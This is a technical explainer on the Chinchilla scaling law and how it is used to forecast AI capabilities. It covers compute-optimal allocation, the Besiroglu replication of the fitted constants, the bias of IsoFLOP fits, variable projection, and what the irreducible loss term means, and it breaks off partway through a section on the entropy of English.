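# Forecasting AI capabilities with the scaling law L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and how uncertain its fitted parameters are

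## The scaling law and the steps from compute to a forecast

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates how well a neural network performs to the resources its developers spend on training it. The best-known one for language models is

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the scaling law L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is the model's average error at predicting text, N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of text it is trained on, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from existing models. Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they use the law to choose its size in advance. Forecasters put in values of N and D that nobody has tried, calculate the error, and then try to work out what a model with that error could do and when somebody could afford to build it.

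The same error has recently come up in discussions of how fast AI should advance. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on this number and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the trend for their own models.

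### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm works through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow.

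The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the surprise at that token is −ln p, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The surprise is 0.69 nats for a token given probability one half and zero for a token given probability one. The loss is the average surprise over a large amount of unseen text, so lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of Kaplan and colleagues would have a loss of 10.8 nats. At 1.92 nats, a typical loss for a large model of 2022, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about seven tokens. Losses are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary and a test text, because splitting the text into different tokens changes the surprise per token.

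Compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That gives 6N operations per token, and over D tokens

C ≈ 6ND

This leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the text the network processes at once.

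### The three terms

E is the irreducible loss, the part that does not depend on model size (N) or the amount of training data (D). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) equates E with the entropy of natural text, which is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. This is an interpretation, since in practice E is the constant that makes the curve fit best.

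The parameter term, A/N^α, is the penalty for having a finite network, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The data term, B/D^β, is the penalty for training for a limited number of steps on a sample of all possible text. The two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, respectively, and their sum is called the reducible loss. The coefficients A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they fall. With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, doubling N removes about 21 percent of the parameter term, and doubling D removes about 18 percent of the data term.

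Increasing N or D alone soon has little effect. If N increases while D stays fixed, the loss approaches E + B/D^β. Likewise, it approaches E + A/N^α if D increases while N stays fixed. Adding the two terms also assumes that an extra billion parameters lowers the loss of a model of a given size by the same amount, however much text it is trained on.

### How the law took this form

Kaplan and colleagues made scaling laws the standard tool for planning language models. They fitted a separate power law for each resource, assuming the others were plentiful. For parameters it was L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the whole loss by 0.95. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. But a pure power law falls to zero as N grows, and the loss on partly unpredictable text cannot reach zero. Kaplan and colleagues note that performance must flatten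 out at some point. They also give a joint formula that couples N and D instead of adding a separate term for each.

Later the same year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added a floor to the scaling law in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, writing the loss as a constant plus a power law. They studied models of images, video and mathematics as well as text. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the power law as the KL divergence between the data and the model, which is the model's extra surprise per token compared with a perfect predictor. The constant was clearly visible in the curves for images but not for language, and they acknowledged that even the largest language models of the time gave no meaningful estimate of it.

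*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) had already proposed an additive formula with two power laws and a constant for image classifiers and for language models of at most 41 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues applied this form to large language models, using more than 400 training runs on models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

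Hoffmann and colleagues' results changed how developers allocated compute. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and tokens should grow about equally. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, so the loss partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better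 on a large range of tasks, and the five-parameter equation became known as the Chinchilla law.

### The compute-optimal frontier

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget C. A larger model then means fewer tokens, because D = C/(6N). Putting this into the law leaves a function of N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

The parameter term falls as N rises and the data term climbs. The best N is where the two changes cancel. Differentiating with respect to ln N and setting the result to zero gives

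αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, a one percent increase in the model's size lowers the parameter term by exactly as much as the matching one percent cut in tokens raises the data term. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that there is only one such point and that it is the minimum, since the reducible loss is strictly convex in ln N. Replacing D by C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

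N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The best model size grows with compute C as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens grows as C^(α/(α+β)). When α is larger, the parameter term falls faster as the model grows, so more of any added compute should go to data and less to model size.

The last step is to put N_opt and D_opt back into the law. The parameter term contains N^(−α), which is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term contains D^(−β), which is proportional to the same thing. Both penalties therefore shrink at one common rate along the frontier:

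L_opt − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

γ is smaller than either exponent, and when α and β are equal it is half of each, because every increase in compute has to pay for growth in both directions. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues γ is about 0.155. Ten times the compute then removes 30 percent of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute.

### A worked example

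Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the unrounded constants from comments in the source file of the Hoffmann paper. They are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. For Chinchilla, with N = 7 × 10^10 and D = 1.4 × 10^12, the terms are

A/N^α = 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.3392 ≈ 0.085

B/D^β = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.2849 ≈ 0.142

and the predicted loss is 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 ≈ 1.921 nats per token. Almost nine tenths of that is E. An infinitely large model with the same training text would get to 1.836, and the same model with infinite text to 1.779.

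The table compares this with Gopher and with the split that the frontier formula recommends for Chinchilla's compute of about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
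| Frontier split | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 0.102 | 0.122 | 1.918 |

Gopher's loss is only 0.046 nats above Chinchilla's, but on these constants a compute-optimal run would reach Gopher's loss with about a third of Gopher's compute. Much of the difficulty in forecasting arises because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute.

The last row is odd because Chinchilla was supposed to be compute-optimal, yet the optimal model under this fit is much smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues also used two other methods to choose Chinchilla's size, and those gave larger optimal models. The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues bring the best ratio back to about 20 tokens per parameter. Cutting the model by two fifths and adding a trillion tokens changes the predicted loss by only 0.003 nats. Loss varies so little near the optimum that a forecaster can predict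 it nearly correctly even with a fairly inaccurate estimate of the best split.

Developers often depart from the compute-optimal frontier on purpose, because a smaller model costs less each time somebody uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter only minimises the loss for a given training budget. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, LLaMA-2 7B had 286, and Llama 3 8B had 1,875. The Hoffmann constants apply loosely at best to Llama 3 8B, because its text and vocabulary are different, but if they did apply, a compute-optimal run could match its loss with roughly 40 percent of its training compute. A forecast for a model of this kind needs N and D separately, because total compute alone would make the model look better than it is.

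### Four steps from compute to a date

To forecast capabilities, researchers first train a series of smaller models, record the final losses and search for the five constants that best fit them. The losses are somewhat noisy, and there are often only a few dozen. The search returns a single set of constants, even when quite different sets would fit about as well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives an artificial example of two fits whose errors are both within 1 percent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the range of the training runs, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ by a factor of 74.6.

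The second step is to extrapolate by putting the N and D of the future model into the fitted law. The extrapolation distance is the ratio of the new model's compute to that of the largest run in the fit. An error in an exponent has little effect inside the fitted range, but Zhao and Ren point out that its effect on the forecast grows with the logarithm of this distance. For a run on the frontier with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the constants above predict a loss of about 1.803, 0.114 nats below the frontier loss at Chinchilla's own budget. If that prediction is too low by 0.01, reaching 1.803 will take about 1.75 times as much compute as forecast. Statistical error bars also don't cover the risk that the law will no longer fit when the larger model is trained. The constants describe one family of models on one kind of text, and the architecture and the data will probably have changed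 by then.

The forecaster then has to turn a loss into a capability, but the equation doesn't connect a loss of 1.803 nats to the ability to write a sound research paper. One approach treats the reducible loss as a measure of how easily a judge could tell the model's text from human text. Another fits a second curve from loss to benchmark scores. Both add a new relationship with its own errors, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that predicting task performance from pretraining has proved harder than predicting the loss. Some abilities appear suddenly at scale, after smaller models have shown no sign of them.

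Training after pretraining further weakens the link between loss and capability. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. That stage now matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a combined index of benchmarks began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived and the leading laboratories turned more to reinforcement learning. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

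The final step turns the required compute into a date. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, spending on the largest training runs and the price of hardware determine how much physical compute a developer can buy in a given year. Multiplying that by the efficiency gain from better algorithms gives effective compute, and the milestone arrives in the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement. All of these trends are uncertain, and algorithmic progress is especially hard to estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and uses newer models to estimate a 16-fold to 60-fold annual fall. The higher figures include gains from later training stages, so the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing, and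 a forecaster has to decide which one applies. If a milestone needs a thousand times today's effective compute and physical compute stays flat, it is a little over six years away at a threefold annual rate and less than two years away at a 60-fold rate.

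## How the five parameters are estimated from training runs

A scaling law is fitted to a table that lists N, D and the final loss for each training run. Hoffmann and colleagues analysed theirs in three ways. In Approach 1, they trained models of fixed sizes on varying numbers of tokens and found the best model at each level of compute. In Approach 2, the IsoFLOP fit, they compared models of different sizes at the same compute budget. In Approach 3, the direct surface fit, they estimated all five constants at once. Forecasters mostly need Approach 3, because the other two give the best N and D for a compute budget but no formula for the loss at other values of N and D.

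### The direct surface fit

The fit starts with a change of variables. The search works on e = ln E, a = ln A and b = ln B, so E, A and B stay positive whatever values it tries. Logarithms also tame their range: values of A between 1 and 72 billion become values of a between 0 and 25. The parameter term is now exp(a − α ln N), the data term is exp(b − β ln D), and the logarithm of the predicted loss is

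ln L̂ = ln[exp(a − α ln N) + exp(b − β ln D) + exp(e)]

Programmers call this function log-sum-exp. For each run, the residual r is the log of the predicted loss minus the log of the observed loss, so it measures proportional error. If a run ended at 2.50 nats and the law gives 2.52, the residual is 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

Each residual then goes through the Huber function, which treats small and large errors differently:

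H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ, with δ = 0.001

Ordinary least squares would square every residual, so a few failed runs could pull the whole curve towards them. If one run is 70 percent off the curve (a residual of 0.53) and another is 0.8 percent off, the first counts about 4,400 times as much as the second under squared error, but about 70 times as much under the Huber function. Hoffmann and colleagues found that with a larger δ the law followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs badly. Their value of δ is also close to the noise in training. When they trained five models of 1.1 billion parameters on different random subsets of the data, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.0026 nats around a mean of 2.488, or about 0.1 percent.

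The best constants minimise the total of H over all the runs, which I will call the fitting error to distinguish it from the language models' loss. No formula gives these constants, so an optimiser, L-BFGS, searches for them. It starts from a guess and reduces the fitting error step by step, using the error's slope and an estimate of its curvature built up from earlier steps. It stops when further progress falls below a threshold. The fitting error can have several local minima, and the optimiser may stop at one that is not the lowest, so researchers run it from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest fitting error. The original grid had five values each for α and β (0 to 2), five for e (−1 to 1) and six each for a and b (0 to 25), which makes 4,500 starting points.

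Even then, nobody knows how close the best fit is to the true minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei, whose branch-and-bound method can compute a lower bound on the fitting error, found that searches from a similar grid ended with errors 2 to 180 percent above the minimum on four real datasets.

The last step is to estimate the uncertainty in each parameter, usually with the bootstrap. From a table of 240 runs, the researcher draws 240 at random with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all, and fits the law again. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of each parameter across the refits estimates its standard error. This only works if the optimiser finds the minimum of the fitting objective in every refit.

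### The Chinchilla replication

In the best-known application of this method, by Hoffmann and colleagues, the optimiser stopped before reaching the minimum. Besiroglu and colleagues discovered this without the original data. They worked from a scatter plot of the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, with compute and model size on its axes and the loss shown by colour. They converted the PDF to a vector format, read off each point's position and matched its colour against the scale beside the plot. The scale had 256 shades, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01 nats.

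This gave 245 runs. The five with the fewest tokens per parameter (below 0.4) had much higher losses than other models with similar compute, by up to 70 percent. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of the main fit and applied the published method to the remaining 240.

| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
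| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| β/(α+β), the growth exponent of the best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |
| Training runs | over 400 | 240 | |

The differences in E and β are far too large to be due to chance. B is five times its old value, but its standard error is so large that the change is not statistically significant on its own. The changes in A and α are not significant either. Putting the five outliers back in raises B to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, so the data hardly determine it.

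Two separate mistakes made the original law fit badly. The more visible one was that the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is the exponent of a very large number, even this small rounding noticeably changes the predicted loss. For a run on 10^11 tokens, it multiplies the data term by (10^11)^0.0049, or about 1.13. This adds roughly 0.04 nats to the predicted loss, which is nearly the whole predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

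Besiroglu and colleagues measured how much of the poor fit came from rounding the constants. They converted the fitting error into a log-likelihood, which scores how probable the observed losses are under a given law. The rounded constants scored 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refit 880, so restoring the missing digits closed 87 percent of the gap. The remaining 42 points are still overwhelming evidence against the original constants (p ≈ 10^−16).

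The rest of the gap came from the optimiser. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber errors over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging leaves the minimum in the same place but divides the slope by the number of runs, here more than 400. An optimiser with a fixed stopping threshold can then stop before it reaches the minimum. The Huber errors were already tiny, with a residual of 1 percent contributing only about 0.00001, so the search ended early, at constants that were reasonable but not the best. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the original paper, confirmed the cause.

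Early stopping also explains why the original paper's error bars were so narrow. The paper gave the exponent β/(α+β) an interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which is 0.001 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower would require 50² = 2,500 times as many runs as the 240 they fitted, or 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues had between 400 and 500. Their bootstrap refits had also stopped early, each close to where it started, so the narrow spread of the results mostly reflected the shared starting point rather than the data.

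The correction also removed the conflict between the fitted law and Chinchilla's size. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants gave an optimum of 59 tokens per parameter (Besiroglu and colleagues put it at about 70), while Approaches 1 and 2 gave about 20. At the optimum, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. With the original constants and Chinchilla's N and D, the left side is 0.029 and the right side is 0.041, so one percent more tokens would lower the loss 1.4 times as much as one percent more parameters. The predicted optimum is therefore a smaller model trained on more text. With the corrected constants, the two sides are nearly equal, at 0.028 and 0.027. The optimum at the same budget is then about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is close to the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

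I find the refit's agreement with the other two methods the most persuasive part of the replication, because the refit was not constrained to agree with them. But the ratio is still imprecise. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found the data compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Other people had built on the old constants before the error was found. Besiroglu and colleagues list nostalgebraist's blog post *chinchilla's wild implications*, which argued that developers might run out of training text, and work by Sardana and colleagues on how to size a model when the cost of serving it matters. Epoch AI had itself used the constants to put an upper bound on the compute needed for a model that could replace human researchers. Forecasts like Epoch AI's extrapolate furthest, so a wrong exponent affects them most.

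### The IsoFLOP fit and its bias

Many laboratories avoid the five-constant search altogether and use Approach 2. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, count DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. The procedure is simple:

1. Choose several compute budgets. At each one, train models of different sizes, giving the smaller models more tokens so that 6ND stays the same.
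2. At each budget, plot the loss against ln N, fit a parabola through the points and read off the N at its lowest point.
3. Plot the logarithm of these best sizes against the logarithm of compute and fit a straight line. Its slope estimates β/(α+β), and its height sets the best size at any given budget.

All of this needs only ordinary regression, which always has a single answer. The weakness is in the parabola. Let w = ln(N/N_opt), and let P and Q be the parameter term and the data term at the optimum. Along a line of constant compute the scaling law becomes

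L = E + P·exp(−αw) + Q·exp(βw), with αP = βQ

Expanding this around w = 0 gives

L ≈ L_min + ½·αP(α+β)·w² + ⅙·αP(β²−α²)·w³

The squared term is the parabola. The cubed term disappears only when α and β are equal. Otherwise the loss curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, and a symmetrical parabola fitted to it has its minimum in the wrong place.

Czech and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data with no noise. They treated the Chinchilla law with rounded exponents as true, calculated losses for 15 model sizes at each of five budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, and centred each set of sizes on the true optimum. Approach 2 still gave the wrong answer. They repeated the test on an invented law in which α is three times β. The table shows the error in the optimal number of tokens extrapolated to 10^24 FLOP.

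| Sizes sampled around the optimum | Error with Chinchilla exponents | Error with α = 3β |
|---|---|---|
| ½ to 2 times | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| ¼ to 4 times | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| ⅛ to 8 times | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| 1/16 to 16 times | −5.1% | −23.1% |

More data would not help, because there is no noise to average out. The shift is the same at every budget, so the final line has the correct slope and only its intercept is wrong.

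Real experiments also have the problem that nobody knows the optimum before training the models. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, an earlier web version of the paper, works through a case where α equals β but every set of runs is centred on three times the optimal number of tokens. With sizes from ⅛ to 8 times the centre, the method overestimates the optimal tokens by 2.6 percent. If the centre drifts as the budgets grow, the slope is wrong as well, and the error increases with extrapolation distance. In the simulations that combined a drifting centre with α = 3β, the error reached almost 35 percent. Czech and colleagues see signs of both problems in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

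To estimate the dollar cost of this, they read the Llama 3 runs off the published figure and fitted them with both methods. Their IsoFLOP exponent, 0.5368, matches the 0.537 that Meta reported, so the data they recovered are probably accurate. At the budget of Llama 3 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Approach 2 gave about 60 percent more tokens than the direct fit, and a correspondingly smaller model. According to the direct fit, a better split between model size and tokens would have reached the same loss with 6.5 percent less compute, saving about $1.4 million (90 percent interval $412,000 to $2.9 million).

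That estimate assumes the direct fit is correct, and nobody has trained the alternative model to check. The lopsided valley is not the main cause of the waste, because α and β are nearly equal for Llama 3. When Czech and colleagues simulated a Llama 3 experiment with a narrow range of sizes and a drifting centre, the waste was only 0.2 percent. Most of the 6.5 percent disappeared once they removed off-centre points and budgets where the runs barely curved, after which the two methods nearly agreed. So a careful experimenter can get good results from Approach 2. The waste matters less to a forecaster than to Meta, because with the γ of 0.155 from the Hoffmann constants, losing 6.5 percent of the compute raises the reducible loss by about 1 percent.

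### Variable projection

The usual reason for preferring parabolas is that the direct fit is unstable. Czech and colleagues traced the instability to the shape of the fitting error near its minimum. Using noise-free data from the law with α = 3β, they calculated how sharply the error curves in different directions. The curvature in the steepest direction was 3.5 × 10^11 times that in the flattest, a ratio known as the condition number. The steep directions mostly involve α and β, while the two flattest lie almost entirely along A and B. An optimiser therefore settles the exponents quickly, then stops because the error is barely changing, even though A and B are still inaccurate. The original Chinchilla fit was vulnerable to stopping early in this way.

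Their remedy uses the fact that the law is simple once α and β are known. N^(−α) and D^(−β) are then just two columns of numbers, and the loss is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

L = E·1 + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Once α and β are fixed, finding the best E, A and B is ordinary linear regression, which a computer solves exactly in one step. The search can therefore try pairs of α and β, solve for the other three constants each time and keep the pair with the lowest error. Statisticians call this variable projection. In the same example it reduces the condition number to about 11. It also allows a finer grid, because 1,024 starting points cover 32 values of each exponent when the search is over two exponents, compared with four values of each constant when it is over all five.

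On noise-free data the method recovered all five constants almost perfectly, but its advantage was smaller once noise was added. Czech and colleagues ran 9,216 simulated fits per method on the law with α = 3β and a drifting centre, and recorded the worst error in β/(α+β). It was 716 percent for Approach 2, 296 percent for a direct fit from a single random start, 44 percent for the direct fit with log-sum-exp and a grid, and 34 percent for variable projection. The noise was mostly heavier than in real experiments, so the largest errors overstate those likely in practice. In another test, with realistic noise and conditions under which Approach 2 has no bias, its estimates had about eight times the variance of those from the other methods. A properly executed direct fit is therefore nearly as good as variable projection, though there are more ways to get it wrong.

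Variable projection makes the search easier but does not add information to the data. If the runs are compatible with many values of B, it will reliably find the best one, but the others will fit almost as well. The estimates also depend on how error is measured, and both of the following choices are valid. Czech and colleagues refitted 217 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and got E = 1.905 and β = 0.459 with squared errors on the loss itself, but E = 1.827 and β = 0.408 with a Huber function.

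### How much practice varies

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, 45 of which fitted an explicit law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released the scores or model checkpoints that a replication would need. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Papers that disclosed the number of data points per law used from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Most papers reported no meaningful check of the fitted law, such as testing it on a larger model.

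Some teams minimise a Huber loss with L-BFGS, some use optimisers designed for training neural networks, and at least one used only a grid search. A common shortcut is to take logarithms of all the variables and fit a straight line, but Li and colleagues advise against this because it distorts the errors. This shortcut also cannot fit E directly, since a power law plus a constant is not a straight line on logarithmic axes.

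To see how much these choices matter, they refitted the law to three datasets: the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, an earlier team's models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion. On the Chinchilla data, starting the search at the published constants gave nearly the published law, even though the full grid of 4,500 starting points found other constants with a lower fitting error. A researcher who starts from the published constants can therefore appear to confirm them. On their own models, the full grid gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's, which they attribute to many local minima. I suspect that flat directions like those Czech and colleagues describe could produce the same result.

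Changing the error measure mattered less than most other choices, but the recommended amounts of data still varied widely. Decisions made before fitting also mattered. Using one learning rate for models of every size, instead of tuning it for each, changed the fitted law dramatically, and so did leaving out the largest models. The range of tokens-per-parameter ratios among the runs also skewed the estimated optimum.

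Researchers disagree about whether to include losses recorded partway through training, which provide many more data points without extra training runs. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws and found that including these intermediate losses substantially improves accuracy. Li and colleagues got more stable fits from them in some cases, but not reliably. The learning-rate problem that misled Kaplan and colleagues arose from such losses, which is a reason for caution. Choshen and colleagues also found that models trained from different random starting values vary a good deal, so several small runs can be more useful than a single large one.

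### Which conclusions survive

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up surprisingly well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper do not match the listed architectures. A standard formula gives counts that differ from the reported ones for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average and by up to 15.2 percent. A modified formula, which counts five blocks of attention weights per layer instead of four, reproduces 44 of the 50 reported counts. Schaeffer and colleagues used Besiroglu's code to fit the law three times, once with the reported counts and once with the counts from each formula. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the optimal ratio stayed near 20.

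An error of this kind does little harm. If every count is too high by a factor c, then A/N^α equals (A·c^α)/(cN)^α, so the same curve fits with a larger A. For c = 1.15, A increases by about 5 percent, and its standard error is already 26 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to test the result. Random noise mainly widened the error bars. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model affected the result more, because 40 million extra parameters almost double the smallest model but barely change the largest. As the added constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and E from 1.565 to 1.897, and the optimal ratio stopped being constant as compute grew. Stretching or compressing the whole range of model sizes also changed α and made the ratio vary with compute.

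An additive error in the parameter count is easy to make because some researchers count a model's embedding table and others don't. The table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, accounts for about 16 million of the 42 million parameters in the smallest Chinchilla model but only about 1 percent of those in the largest. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a comparison by Pearce and Song in which including the embeddings raised α from 0.135 to 0.366.

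Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still trust Chinchilla's advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, and their evidence supports this for moderate errors. It gives much less reason to trust forecasts of the loss. Across their additive distortions, the estimate of E varied by 0.33 nats, almost three times the 0.114-nat reduction in loss that the original constants predict from a hundredfold increase in compute over Chinchilla. The largest distortions are deliberately extreme, but they show that a fit can produce a sensible ratio of tokens to parameters even when its estimate of E is badly wrong.

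## What the irreducible term E means and how much a forecast depends on it

E makes up most of Chinchilla's predicted loss, and its share grows with scale, so a forecast depends more on E the further it extrapolates. Some forecasters subtract E from the loss to measure how far a model is from perfect prediction, which is valid only if E is the entropy of the text, the loss of an ideal predictor.

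### Loss as entropy plus KL divergence

Let P be the true probability of a token in a given context and Q the probability that a model gives it. The model's expected surprise in that context is −Σ P ln Q, summed over the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ P ln P gives

−Σ P ln Q = −Σ P ln P + Σ P ln(P/Q)

The first term on the right is the entropy. The other is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose that two tokens are equally likely and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its expected surprise is 0.916 nats, of which 0.693 is entropy and 0.223 is KL divergence. Averaging over all contexts gives

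loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes, this identity is exact and holds for any model.

It is natural to equate E with the entropy and the reducible loss with the KL divergence, as Henighan and colleagues did. But the identity contains the true probabilities, which nobody knows, whereas E comes from extrapolating a curve. If H is the true entropy, then

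KL divergence = (L − E) + (E − H)

Any error in E therefore causes an equally large error in the estimated KL divergence. For Chinchilla, the original constants give a reducible loss of 0.228 nats per token, while the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.157.

### Entropy of text or limit of a model family

E can be read as the entropy of the text if a large enough network can represent the ideal predictor and enough text lets training find it. The KL divergence then goes to zero as N and D grow, leaving only the entropy. Theorists often assume this reading. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), for instance, defines E as the irreducible entropy of the data distribution. Some empirical evidence also supports it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how the loss falls as models see more of the preceding text. With enough training data, different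 classes of model converge on the same curve, which suggests that the curve is a property of the text rather than the models.

The rival reading is that E is only the loss that one family of models approaches, given its architecture, training method, context length, tokeniser and dataset. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, point out that natural language has no true generating model, so its entropy has no intrinsic definition. The entropy of an artificial language does have one. For example, if each token depends only on the one before it, the entropy can be calculated from the table of transition probabilities. A learner that counts pairs of tokens in such a language has an expected loss of E + B/D, plus smaller terms, where E is exactly the entropy.

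On real text, the fitted E depends on the experiment. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with a context of 100 tokens on educational web pages and got E = 2.80 nats per token. They also made a rougher estimate of the same corpus's entropy, 3.18, from fits that varied only N or only D. Their refit of the Chinchilla runs gave E = 1.82. The Chinchilla models used different text and a different tokeniser, so architecture and context explain only part of the difference. A deeper network with a longer context would very probably reach a loss below 2.80 on the same web pages, so 2.80 is not a good estimate of the text's entropy.

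Even with perfect models, context length would be a problem for reading E as the entropy of text. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters changed with the number of characters they had already seen. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four agreed almost perfectly on a large web corpus, although different organisations had trained them with different tokenisers. This agreement favours the entropy reading, but the loss was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Only poetry seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues consider it possible that the entropy per character would eventually fall to zero, as Wolfgang Hilberg conjectured in 1990, though much more slowly than data from short contexts would suggest.

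"The entropy of text" is therefore a different number for each length of context. A fitted E contains three things:

fitted E = entropy given the context the model sees + KL divergence the family cannot remove + fitting error

For large, well-trained transformers, the middle part may be small. E is then close to an entropy, but one specific to the dataset and context length, so doubling the context window could lower E even if the text stayed the same.

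### Comparison with the entropy of English

Most published estimates of the entropy of English are in bits per character, so a comparison needs a conversion:

bits per character = nats per token / (0.693 × characters per token)

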